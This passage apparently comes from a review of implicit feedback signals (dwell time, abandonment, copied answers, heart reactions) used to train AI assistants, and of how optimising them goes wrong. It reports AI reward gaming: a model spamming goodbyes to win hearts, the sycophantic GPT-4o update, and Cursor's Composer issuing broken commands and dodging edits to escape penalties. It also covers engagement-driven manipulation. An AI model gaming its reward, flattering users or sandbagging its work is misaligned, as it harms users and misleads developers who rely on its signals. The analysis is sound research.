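With brain signals, the robot completed the task in 39% of attempts late in training. It never succeeded when it received only the rewards for success and penalties for collisions, and it succeeded in 54% of attempts when the researchers added detailed rewards for following a good path. Kim and colleagues call the 39% and 54% results comparable, though a gap of 15 percentage points is large.

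The robot was simulated, and nobody watched it. During training, the researchers replayed brain signals from an existing dataset, recorded while 12 people watched a different robot. The experiment therefore shows that a robot can learn from an error signal about as noisy as a real one, but not that the robot learned what any of those people wanted from it.

Even a fairly accurate decoder can also raise mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose the classifier correctly identifies 80% of errors and 80% of correct movements, and one movement in 20 is an error. An alarm is then four times as likely after an error as after a correct movement, which raises the probability of an error from 5% to only 17%. If a robot stopped at every alarm, most of its stops would be unnecessary. During training, the robot can average over many attempts, so random false alarms do less harm.

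Averaging doesn't help if the signal responds to the wrong thing. In the original recordings, the errors were robot actions that violated people's expectations. A robot that takes an unusual but better route might also surprise people, and if the classifier labeled that surprise as an error, the robot would learn to choose predictable actions over better ones.

### Errors that people leave uncorrected

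If someone doesn't correct a robot or an assistant, the most convenient conclusion is that they were satisfied. There are at least three other explanations:

- They didn't notice the error. A mug that is slightly too high looks much like one at the right height, and a wrong figure in a long report looks like any other figure.
- Correcting it wasn't worth the effort. If a badly placed cup costs someone 0.3 and a push costs them 0.5, they will leave the cup where it is every time, although they mind.
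- They deferred to the machine. They saw something odd but assumed that the robot had a reason for it, or that the assistant knew better.

A machine's design affects how people react to its mistakes. Losey and colleagues kept some resistance in their robot arm because a person who can't feel where the arm is heading doesn't know whether it needs another push. But a fluent, confident answer may make users check it less carefully, as the clarifying questions did in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues.

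Suppose an assistant gets 20% of its answers wrong. Users notice 60% of the errors, think 70% of those are worth correcting, and in 70% of those cases trust their own judgment over the assistant's. They would therefore correct 29% of all errors. If they never correct a right answer, an uncorrected answer has a 15% chance of being wrong, compared with 20% for all answers. A developer who labeled every uncorrected answer as good would mislabel about one in seven, and most of those would be errors that users are bad at noticing or no longer bother to fix.

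## Abandonment and silence

Someone who leaves without a word is even harder to interpret than someone who leaves an error uncorrected, because the system may not know whether they read the answer at all. Researchers speak of abandonment when a person ends an interaction without a click, a reply or any other closing action. There are four main explanations:

- They got what they needed.
- They gave up.
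- Something interrupted them.
- They went elsewhere, for example to another website or to a friend.

*Leaving So Soon?* (2012) surveyed people right after they abandoned a web search to find out why. According to Abualsaud's thesis on abandoned searches, 186 people at Microsoft took part. They were dissatisfied with the results in 41% of cases and satisfied in 31%. In most of the other cases, they left for reasons that had little to do with the results. In 13% of cases, for instance, the person had thought of a better query before looking at the results.

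People sometimes search without intending to click. Stamou and Efthimiadis (2009), in *Queries without Clicks*, had 38 computer science students fill in a questionnaire about each search they made for a day, for a total of 908 searches. About 13% of the searches led to no click, and in nearly half of those the student had only wanted to see the list of results. Some were checking how to spell a word. Interruptions accounted for about 5% of the searches without clicks, though a student who was interrupted may not have filled in the questionnaire either.

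### Searches that the results page answers

*Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (Li, Huffman and Tokuda, 2009) introduced the term "good abandonment" for a search that the results page answers, leaving the person no need to click or search again. The study used 3,600 abandoned queries from Google's 2008 logs, covering phones and computers in three countries. A query counted as abandoned if no click or further query followed within 24 hours.

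The researchers classified the queries by hand. They read each query on its own and judged whether an ideal results page could answer it. A page could answer "1 USD in GBP", but not "free ringtones", because the person wants the download itself. The share of abandoned queries that a page could at least possibly have answered was much higher on phones:

| Country | Phones | Computers |
|---|---|---|
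| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

They then looked at the page Google had returned, which on average clearly or possibly answered 70% of these queries on phones and 56% on computers. *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search* (Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2016) gives the resulting US share of likely good abandonment as 36% of abandoned queries on phones and 14.3% on computers.

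Li and colleagues suggest that phone users avoided opening web pages, which was slow and awkward in 2008, and that they asked simpler questions. Weather made up 18% of the answerable queries on Chinese phones but less than 1% on Chinese computers. Phones have improved since then, so the gap between phones and computers may have changed.

The researchers didn't ask the searchers whether they were satisfied. They describe the figures in the table as an upper bound, but give an example that the bound would miss. One of the researchers was watching a basketball game and searched for "iupui", the abbreviation of a university. He only wanted to know the university's name, saw it on the results page and put his phone away. The researchers would have classified his search as an attempt to reach the university's website, which a results page can't replace.

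### Telling good abandonment from bad

Williams and colleagues tried to identify good abandonment from what people did on the results page. Sixty people used a phone to answer five short questions, such as what the score of a recent game was, and rated their satisfaction. The researchers trained a classifier on swipes, how long each part of the page was visible, and the queries, including whether the person rephrased them. It correctly classified 75% of 461 abandoned queries, compared with 68% for always guessing that the person was dissatisfied. On a larger set of queries labeled by crowd workers, it was correct for 68%, compared with 55% for the same guess.

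A simpler rule is to assume that anyone who neither clicks nor rephrases the query is satisfied. It was right only 61% of the time in the phone study and 53% on the larger set, worse than always guessing that the user was dissatisfied. In the phone study, users neither clicked nor rephrased after 93% of satisfying queries, but they also did neither after 54% of unsatisfying ones, which gives this kind of silence a likelihood ratio of about 1.7 in favor of satisfaction.

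Total time on the results page was unrelated to satisfaction, which is another reason to distrust dwell time cutoffs. People who spent longer on the boxes that answer a question directly were slightly more satisfied, and people who swiped more were slightly less satisfied.

The 75% figure probably overstates the classifier's performance. Participants gave one rating per task, and the researchers assumed that in a successful task every query before the last had failed. Rephrasing therefore helped determine the labels, and the classifier also used it to predict them. A classifier that used only swipes and viewing time reached 70%.

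Mouse movements seem to be weaker evidence. In *Query Abandonment Prediction with Recurrent Neural Models of Mouse Cursor Movements*, Brückner, Arapakis and Leiva (2021) trained a neural network on 107 abandoned searches. Given one good and one bad abandonment, the network would rank the good one higher about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. People spent roughly the same time on the page whether the abandonment was good or bad.

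Search engines now often put an AI-written answer on the results page, which makes good abandonment more important to measure. In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), trained judges reviewed recordings of complete search sessions at Microsoft. The judges considered 53% of 1,895 abandoned queries successful, and 6.5% of 5,009 queries with clicks unsuccessful. The researchers deliberately oversampled difficult sessions, so these rates don't represent all searches.

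Their classifier treats an abandoned query as successful if the person spent time on the results page without scanning far down it, and didn't then rephrase the query in a way that suggests a struggle. Its balanced accuracy on abandoned queries, which is the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, was 68%. An earlier rule scored 45%, slightly worse than chance. If the new classifier is equally accurate on successes and failures, a "successful" label has a likelihood ratio of about 2.1, which would raise the probability of success in this sample from 53% to 71%.

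Predictions of good abandonment, in which a user leaves without clicking because the results page already answered their question, are too uncertain to judge one person's search, but they can help compare two versions of a search engine. In one experiment, a new ranking increased clicks, which alone would have suggested a clear improvement, but it reduced predicted good abandonment, and overall success did not change significantly.

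The judges inferred success from what they could see. If someone read a wrong answer, believed it and left, the recording would look like a success. This matters more for AI-written answers than for a currency converter, because readers often can't tell when those answers are wrong.

### When a conversation with an assistant ends

People usually leave a chat assistant without clicking anything, whether the answer was good or bad. What they did just before leaving can help to show why they left. The woman who wrote to her landlord copied the answer, which makes success likely. If she had left while the assistant was still writing, she might have read all she needed, lost patience or had to go. A return the next day with the same request would suggest that the first answer failed, although her landlord may have ignored the letter. People who go elsewhere are the hardest to detect. If she had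 pasted her question into a rival assistant, the first company's log would record only that she left. A typed goodbye confirms that the person meant to stop, though some companion apps respond by trying to keep the person talking, as a later section describes.

Conversation logs can contain little evidence of what people do after receiving shopping advice. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, examined 67 conversations in which people asked an AI assistant for help with a possible purchase, most often a place to stay. The assistant suggested options or places to buy in 52 of them. In 49 of the 67, the user wrote nothing more about the purchase. In the other 18, users sent 47 further messages asking about prices, cancellation terms and alternatives. Nobody said they had bought anything or decided not to.

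Tannenbaum refuses to report this as a purchase rate of zero. Nobody observed whether people bought anything, so the true share who did could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Even if all 18 people who wrote again had reported what they did, and 9 had bought something, the share for all 67 could be anywhere from 13% (9/67) to 87% (58/67), because the outcomes of the other 49 would still be unknown.

Asking people later gives a very different impression. Tannenbaum cites a July 2026 survey in which 57.5% of American AI users said they had bought something on a chatbot's recommendation. But that is the share of people who have ever done so, not the share of conversations that lead to a purchase. If only 5% of shopping conversations led to one, independently of each other, 58% of people would have bought something after 17 such conversations:

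1 − 0.95^17 = 0.58

The 67 conversations came from a commercial collection and are not a representative sample. A single AI assistant labeled them without an independent human check. Tannenbaum founded the company that owns the collection, and that company helps brands become more visible in AI answers. These are good reasons to doubt the exact counts, but they don't weaken the main point that a log can't show a decision made after it ends.

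### When unhappy users respond more often

Silence also distorts the feedback developers receive, because the people who respond differ from those who don't. Suppose an assistant has 800 satisfied users and 200 dissatisfied ones. If 1% of the satisfied users and 6% of the dissatisfied ones respond, the developer receives 8 positive responses and 12 negative ones. So 60% of the responses are negative, although only 20% of users are dissatisfied. Collecting more responses at the same rates would not correct this bias.

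If the developer knows how likely each group is to respond, weighting solves the problem. Each response counts for

1 / probability of responding

people. A positive response then stands for 1/0.01 = 100 users and a negative one for 1/0.06 = 16.7. The 8 positive responses represent 800 users and the 12 negative ones represent 200, which is the correct result.

Hwang and colleagues could use such weights to estimate how common good abandonment is, because they chose how often to sample each kind of session. A developer who waits for feedback doesn't choose who responds, and the responses alone don't reveal the probabilities. Very different groups of users can produce exactly the same feedback:

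| Satisfied users | Share who respond | Dissatisfied users | Share who respond | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1% | 200 | 6% | 8 positive, 12 negative |
| 600 | 1.3% | 400 | 3% | 8 positive, 12 negative |
| 400 | 2% | 600 | 2% | 8 positive, 12 negative |

Developers can estimate how response rates vary with things they record for everyone, such as the device or the length of the conversation. But responding depends on satisfaction, which they know only for the people who respond. Weighting also fails for people who never respond, because there is no response to give more weight to.

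The most reliable remedy is to choose some users at random and try hard to get an answer from all of them. If 80 out of 100 answer and 16 of those are dissatisfied, then between 16% and 36% of the 100 are dissatisfied, whatever the other 20 think. That range is still wide, but the developer can use it to check the weights.

### Learning from copied answers

Actions such as copying an answer create a similar problem for training. Copying suggests that the user liked the answer, but most people who like an answer don't copy it. A reward model trained to treat every uncopied answer as bad will partly learn which kinds of answer people copy, rather than only which ones they like.

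Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a method called ImplicitRM to separate the two. It assumes that a copy requires both liking the answer and being inclined to act on it:

| | Inclined to act | Not inclined to act |
|---|---|---|
| Likes the answer | Copies it | Doesn't copy it |
| Dislikes the answer | Doesn't copy it | Doesn't copy it |

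Three of the four groups look the same in a log. If p is the probability that the user likes the answer and t the probability that they are inclined to act, then

P(copy) = p × t

P(liked, given no copy) = p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

Suppose that p is 60%. In casual conversation, where people rarely copy anything, t might be 20%, and there is still a 55% chance that the user liked an uncopied answer. When someone is researching a factual question for a report, t might be 90%, and the chance falls to 13%, so the missing copy is much stronger evidence of dislike.

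ImplicitRM learns both probabilities from the text of the request and the answer:

1. One small neural network estimates p and another estimates t. Both work from a language model's representation of the text.
2. The method uses these estimates to calculate how likely each uncopied answer is to belong to each of the three silent groups.
3. It trains the networks on the result. A copied answer counts as fully liked, and an uncopied one counts as liked in proportion to its probability. The method then returns to the first step with the updated networks.

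After training, the network that estimates p serves as the reward model.

The method makes two strong assumptions. The first is that anyone who copies an answer likes it, although people also copy bad answers to show colleagues how wrong they are. The second is that, for a given request and answer, liking the answer doesn't affect whether the person is inclined to act. Wang and colleagues prove that the training target is unbiased, meaning correct on average, if the estimated probabilities of the four groups are right. But the log contains only copies, and a copy rate of 12% fits p = 60% and t = 20% just as well as p = 20% and t = 60%. As with the weights for feedback, the data alone may not be enough to determine the probabilities the correction needs.

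In tests on three public datasets, ImplicitRM predicted preferences better than all 15 alternatives by the main measure, R², the share of the variation in preferences that a model explains:

| Dataset | Every uncopied answer counts as bad | Best alternative | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer (helpfulness) | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback (overall quality) | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

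Most of the improvement comes from no longer treating silence as dislike, a mistake several older methods also avoid. The advantage was largest when copies were rare. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's R² was about 0.65 higher than the simplest method's when only 10% of the liked answers were copied, and about 0.10 higher when 90% were.

Wang and colleagues also used the reward models to train two assistants to refuse harmful requests. When one of these assistants was trained with ImplicitRM, another AI model judged 93% of the assistant's answers on one safety test to be safe, compared with 84% when it was trained with a reward model that had treated silence as dislike.

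The experiments simulated copying using datasets with known labels and included no copies by real users. The chance that a simulated user acted depended on whether the answer was good, not on the kind of conversation, so the tests provide little evidence of how well the method handles the difference between casual chat and factual questions. The safety results are the least likely to carry over to real logs, because the simulated users copied only safe answers, while real users who ask for dangerous instructions and get them have good reason to copy them.

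## What happens when a system is trained to produce the signals

The likelihood ratios in earlier sections mostly come from systems that nobody had trained to raise the signals. Once a developer rewards a system for copied answers or long reading times, its behavior changes, and the ratios can change with it. The signal has become a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. The usual argument for why proxies go wrong has five steps:

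1. In ordinary use, the signal tracks value. People tend to spend longer on answers that help them.
2. Training rewards whatever raises the signal.
3. Some ways of raising the signal add no value, such as padding an answer.
4. Some of these cost less than adding value.
5. Training therefore shifts effort toward them, and the link between signal and value weakens.

The conclusion is a form of Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

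### Ten units of effort

Suppose an assistant can divide ten units of effort between quality and padding in an answer. Each unit of quality adds 1 second of dwell time and 1 unit of value for the reader. Each unit of padding adds 2 seconds and subtracts 0.5 units of value, because the reader has to get through it.

| Quality | Padding | Dwell time | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 seconds | 10 |
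| 9 | 1 | 11 seconds | 8.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 seconds | 2.5 |
| 0 | 10 | 20 seconds | −5 |

Before training, the assistant's answers are nine parts quality to one part padding and differ only in total effort. An answer with ten units holds the reader for 11 seconds and is worth 8.5, while one with five units holds the reader for 5.5 seconds and is worth 4.25. A developer who studied these answers would find dwell time a perfect signal, with 0.77 units of value per second, and would expect a 20-second answer to be worth about 15. But an assistant trained to maximize dwell time writes only padding, and its 20-second answer is worth −5. Dwell time predicted value only while the mix of quality and padding stayed the same.

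The first step of this argument fails for signals that were never related to value. In Kelly and Belkin's study, display time was related to usefulness for only one of the seven students, so there was little reason to expect training on it to help, even at the start.

The second step is limited because training can reward only behavior that occurs. An assistant that never pads an answer during training gets no reward for padding. A recommender can't make videos, but the people who make them can learn what it promotes.

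Almost every signal satisfies the third step, but some are hard to increase without adding value. A programmer may accept bad code at a glance, but to stay in the codebase for a month, the code also has to pass tests and colleagues' review.

The result depends mostly on the fourth step. If a unit of padding added only half a second, a unit of quality would hold readers longer, and maximizing dwell time would produce the best possible answer. Padding can also become less effective as more is added. If readers left as soon as an answer contained more than two units of padding, the assistant would maximize dwell time with eight units of quality and two of padding, which gives 12 seconds and a value of 7.

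How far the last step goes depends on optimization pressure, which is how strongly training pushes a system to behave in ways that raise the measured quantity. Light training might move one of the ten units of effort into padding, while heavy training might move all ten.

### Watch time and engagement

YouTube's *Why We Focus on Watch Time* explains that the company adopted watch time as a target because its search and suggestions had rewarded videos for attracting clicks, even when people then abandoned them. A misleading title can easily attract a click, but it can't make anyone keep watching. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that the switch in 2012 to a combination of clicks and watch time reduced clicks at first but increased the number of people who kept coming back.

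*Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time* (2024) describes how YouTube's system predicted watch time. It learned to tell the videos people watched from those they ignored, and gave each watched video a weight equal to the seconds watched. If 100 people see a video in their suggestions and 5 of them watch it for an average of 200 seconds, the weighted odds are

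(5 × 200) / 95 = 10.5

which is close to the true average of 10 seconds per person. The system can therefore rank videos by how much viewing time each suggestion should bring.

Video length confounds watch time. Someone who gives up on a 40-minute video after five minutes adds five times as much watch time as someone who watches a one-minute clip to the end and loves it. Researchers call this duration bias, and it favors long videos just as raw dwell time favors long answers. Fortune (2019) reports that YouTube changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", judged partly from surveys, shares and likes, and later began to track a metric called "quality watch time".

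Ranking by predicted engagement keeps people on a platform. In experiments in 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some users feeds in roughly chronological order, and over the next three months those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. The ranked feeds may have contained posts that people valued more, or posts that were harder to stop reading. Cunningham and colleagues' paper grew out of a workshop of 18 people, most from large platforms. Many participants had found that posts with higher predicted engagement tended to score lower on quality, especially posts about politics and health. Some of the evidence is internal analysis that outsiders can't check.

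In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked 806 Twitter users directly what they wanted to see. At the time, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The researchers collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They showed the user all of these tweets in random order and asked, for each one, whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

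Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility toward the other political side (0.24). This fits the proxy argument for politics, where anger may be an easy way to get a reply, but it doesn't show that engagement ranking generally works against what people say they want.

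The study compared whole rankings, so it can't show what rewarding lingering alone would do. Stated preferences are also imperfect evidence of what users would want on reflection. Re-ranking each user's tweets by stated preference made the selection less angry and less partisan, but partisanship fell mainly because the selection included fewer tweets from the other political side. Attacks on that side remained about as common.

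### Impulses and plans

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that a platform can harm its users this way even if its only goal is to make them happy. The paper models users whose impulses conflict with their plans, like someone who keeps eating potato chips after deciding to stop.

The user looks at one item after another. Each item is worth v on average and takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. After each item there is a probability q that the user still gets something out of continuing. Once they have had enough, they want to leave, but each item has a probability p of triggering an impulse to see one more. The averages are

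items viewed = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the items the user wanted and the second covers those they viewed on impulse. If the net benefit would be negative, the user stays away. With v = 2 and W = 1:

| q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
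| 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The last two users both view ten items, but one gains nothing from the visit and the other gains 10. Session length alone can't distinguish them. After a series of changes that each seemed successful, if the platform makes its content slightly more tempting for the first user, they quit altogether.

Tempting content can sometimes benefit the user. Suppose more tempting items are also more enjoyable, so that v is 2 + p, while q stays at 0.8. The net benefit then rises from 5 to about 6.5 as p goes from 0 to 0.55, then falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.9. In this case, training helps the user at first but later harms them.

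Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that engagement and benefit can diverge even when users don't act on impulse, if content takes longer to give people what they came for. Their example is a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have been enough. A chat assistant could do the same by spreading an answer over three messages.

The model is theoretical and assumes that users correctly predict how much they will gain from a visit. Users who misjudge this might keep coming back to a platform that makes them worse off.

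### Hearts and goodbyes

Han and colleagues provide unusually detailed evidence from a chat assistant, though their signal, the heart reaction, is explicit rather than implicit feedback. They trained three versions of a Llama model with separate reward models for helpfulness, safety and hearts. The weights on helpfulness and safety were always 0.7 and 0.3, and the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

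| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users had been twice as likely to give a heart to a message containing "bye" as to an average message, because hearts often mark a warm goodbye. Saying goodbye is much easier than making a conversation go well. The two versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye in message after message, even to a user typing gibberish.

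The goodbyes are the most obvious gaming but account for little of the rise in hearts. If a "bye" doubles the chance of a heart, raising the share of such answers from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by only about 2%, but hearts actually rose 28%. Much of the rest probably came from a more cheerful tone, and the increase was largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Some of those users may have been better off with a warmer assistant, but the number of hearts doesn't measure that.

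The paper reports helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because the scores have no natural zero. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the original version's answer about 56% of the time, and a gap of 0.07 means about 52%. This is a rough conversion of averages, but it suggests that helpfulness falls modestly at the highest weight and very slightly at the lower weight.

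Before this experiment, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in how often users gave hearts, across ten versions of the assistant that had not been trained on hearts. The model also predicted the direction of the change correctly in the experiment, where users did give more hearts. Hearts were only weakly related to helpfulness, and a more accurate model of hearts would not have fixed that.

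### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and the use of fresher data. The company believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The ratings are explicit feedback, so asking people for a judgment doesn't necessarily avoid the proxy problem. Someone may sincerely approve of a flattering answer and regret acting on it a month later.

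OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. OpenAI judges these trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so the trial partly repeated the measure that training had just raised. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and released the update. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

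OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't report results from training the model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. The episode shows that a model can get good user feedback and still be bad for users, but not how much of the sycophancy came from rewarding that feedback.

### Coding models trained on live use

The code editor Cursor provides evidence about signals that are mostly implicit. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, and Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains it on which suggestions people accept. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the probability of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

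0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should stay silent unless p is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) shows that the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, assuming that people used the editor as much as before. The benefit was that programmers saw fewer suggestions they didn't want.

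A model could also raise its acceptance rate by suggesting only trivial edits, such as a closing bracket. The real reward depends partly on the size of a suggestion, which should reduce this problem. The company doesn't report whether programmers kept the code they accepted, which would be stronger evidence of quality than acceptance.

Cursor also trains Composer, a model that carries out larger coding tasks, and can release a new version every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that its edits survived in the code 2.28% more often after such training, and that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The survival of an edit is an implicit signal, while a dissatisfied follow-up is closer to explicit feedback. The improvements are small, and the company gives no margins of error.

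The team found two kinds of gaming:

- Composer has to issue commands to read files and run programs. The team at first discarded examples with invalid commands, so Composer learned to issue broken ones on tasks where it was likely to fail. It then avoided the penalty for failing. The team fixed this by counting broken commands as failures.
- Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it got no penalty for code it didn't write. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until the team noticed and changed the reward.

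The second case is easy to reproduce with numbers. If the reward is 1 for a good edit, −1 for a bad one and 0 for a question, asking has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of a good edit is below 50%, even if the answer would change nothing. This reward omits the penalty for asking, which was 0.2 in the example of the robot and the two cups.

Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming is harder to get away with in live training, because real users want to finish their work and react when a model fails them. That seems right for these two cases, in which the model did less work. Users are less likely to object to flattery, or to code with a fault they haven't found. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, but many faults take longer to appear.

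### Gaze and hesitation as targets

The evidence above concerns watch time, engagement, reactions and edits, so it bears only indirectly on what would happen if developers rewarded a system for attracting people's gaze or making them hesitate less.

The training experiment by Chang and colleagues comes closer to testing this, but it used a fixed set of answers that people had already read. The models never received a reward for how readers' eyes moved over their new answers, so they could not learn what holds attention. Even without training, a robot can cause misleading signals, as when its arm moves toward the wrong cup and attracts looks that its software then counts as evidence of intent.

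If the proxy argument applies, a system rewarded for total gaze would learn to use whatever attracts the eyes, such as movement, faces and bright colors. A system rewarded for gaze per word might write clumsy sentences, since readers in the laboratory spent more time per word on the rejected answers.

An assistant that offers two options and is rewarded when the user hesitates less could replace the second-best option with a much worse one. In the drift-diffusion model with a = 1, raising the difference in value between the options from 0.5 to 2 cuts the mean decision time from 0.92 to 0.48, although the best option is no better and the user has lost a good alternative. The assistant could also speed up the choice by leaving out a drawback. Whether a real system would learn to do either is an empirical question.

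### Keeping a signal out of the reward

The simplest remedy is to use a signal to interpret what someone wants without rewarding the system for producing it. A robot can use a glance to work out which cup "that one" means but be rewarded in training for bringing the right cup, so it gets no reward for attracting glances. The experiments with gaze and speech show that this kind of interpretation can work, but they didn't compare it with using gaze as a reward, so the case for this remedy rests mainly on reasoning about incentives.

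A signal can also shape a product through a company's choice of which version to launch. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the measures inside a ranking formula from those used to decide whether to launch a change, usually after one or two weeks of testing. If a developer keeps dwell time out of the reward but launches whichever version has the longest dwell time, the product still moves toward longer dwell time, though more slowly.

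### Surveys and later outcomes

Surveys can show how far a signal has drifted from what people want. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks randomly chosen viewers how well a video matches their interests. When Meta's earlier rules identified a video as a match, viewers agreed only 48.3% of the time. The rules were correct for 59.5% of all videos. The reported figures imply that always guessing "no match" would have done slightly better, at about 61%.

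Meta then trained a model to predict the survey answers, with its existing engagement predictions among the inputs. By the same calculation, the likelihood ratio of a predicted match rose from about 1.4 to 2.6. In a test with over 10 million users, the new model increased high survey ratings by 5.4%, reduced low ones by 6.8% and increased total engagement by 5.2%. Engagement signals therefore still contained useful information, and the model learned how to weigh them from the survey answers.

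*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested three survey questions on a large social media platform. Asking people right after a video how likely they were to return for more like it raised the accuracy of predicting whether they came back the next day from 78% to 83%. Asking whether the video matched their interests or was worth their time did not significantly improve the prediction. But people also return to things they regret, and a company that judged its surveys only by how well they predict return would drop the "worth your time" question, which is the closest of the three to considered interest.

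Predicted survey answers are a proxy too. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with actual answers, which means they explained about 4% of the variation. Training a system heavily on such predictions could raise the predicted scores without making anyone more satisfied, so developers should keep surveying people whose answers aren't used in training.

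Running a test for longer can reverse its result. When YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and increased after three months. Facebook removed some of its quality measures for a random group of users, who saw about 0.4% more posts after a month but were less active than other users after two years. Both cases are good evidence against relying on short tests, but they measured later activity, not whether people were glad of the time they had spent.

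### Mixing signals and limiting training

Adding a second signal helps if padding doesn't raise both. In the example with ten units of effort, suppose the reward is dwell time plus w times a rating that measures value exactly. A unit of quality earns 1 + w and a unit of padding earns 2 − 0.5w, so the assistant puts all its effort into quality once w is above 2/3. If readers don't notice padding and rate it at 0, w has to be above 1. If padding makes an answer look thorough and readers rate it as highly as quality, the assistant puts all its effort into padding, however large w is.

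In real systems, mixing helps only up to a point. With a weight of 0.1 on hearts, Han and colleagues saw no repeated goodbyes and little loss of helpfulness, but the share of answers containing "bye" still nearly tripled. The GPT-4o update suggests that adding a signal can also weaken existing ones. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) found that, with simulated users, mixing in safety training or filtering out bad conversations helped only partly and sometimes backfired.

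Developers can also limit how far training moves a model, usually by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

reward − λ × difference from the original model

A larger λ keeps the model closer to its original behavior. In the ten-unit example, if the limit allows only one more unit of effort to go into padding, the answer is worth 7 instead of −5, which is still less than the 8.5 it was worth before training. When the signal and the benefit rise together at first, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' example of content that is both tempting and enjoyable, a limit can keep the early gain and prevent the later harm. The developer needs a separate measure of benefit to know which case applies and where to stop.

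Han and colleagues used such a penalty in all their training, but the goodbyes still appeared. They varied the weight on hearts but not the penalty, so their results don't show whether a stricter penalty would have worked. They suggest, but haven't tested, rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores well on helpfulness. In the ten-unit example, counting dwell time only for answers worth at least 8 would limit padding to 1.3 units, if the developer can measure value well enough to enforce the minimum.

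## When responding to a person's signals becomes manipulation

The padded answers and repeated goodbyes in the previous section didn't depend on knowing anything about the user. A system that reads signals can adapt to each person, which may help them or exploit them. Consider three cases:

- An assistant that is explaining a mortgage slows down when the user looks confused.
- A shopping assistant repeats an offer when the user hesitates.
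- A companion app learns which words keep a lonely user from leaving.

The mortgage assistant and the companion app both detect a signal and change their behavior in response. Most people would call the assistant considerate and the app manipulative, so responding to signals isn't manipulative in itself.

### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about how to define it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reviews the main accounts.

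On one account, manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be a clear example if it worked as well as people imagine. Taken literally, this definition is too narrow because it excludes most guilt trips, since someone who gives in to one has usually thought about what to do. If the definition covers every influence other than rational argument, it is too broad because it includes dressing well for a job interview.

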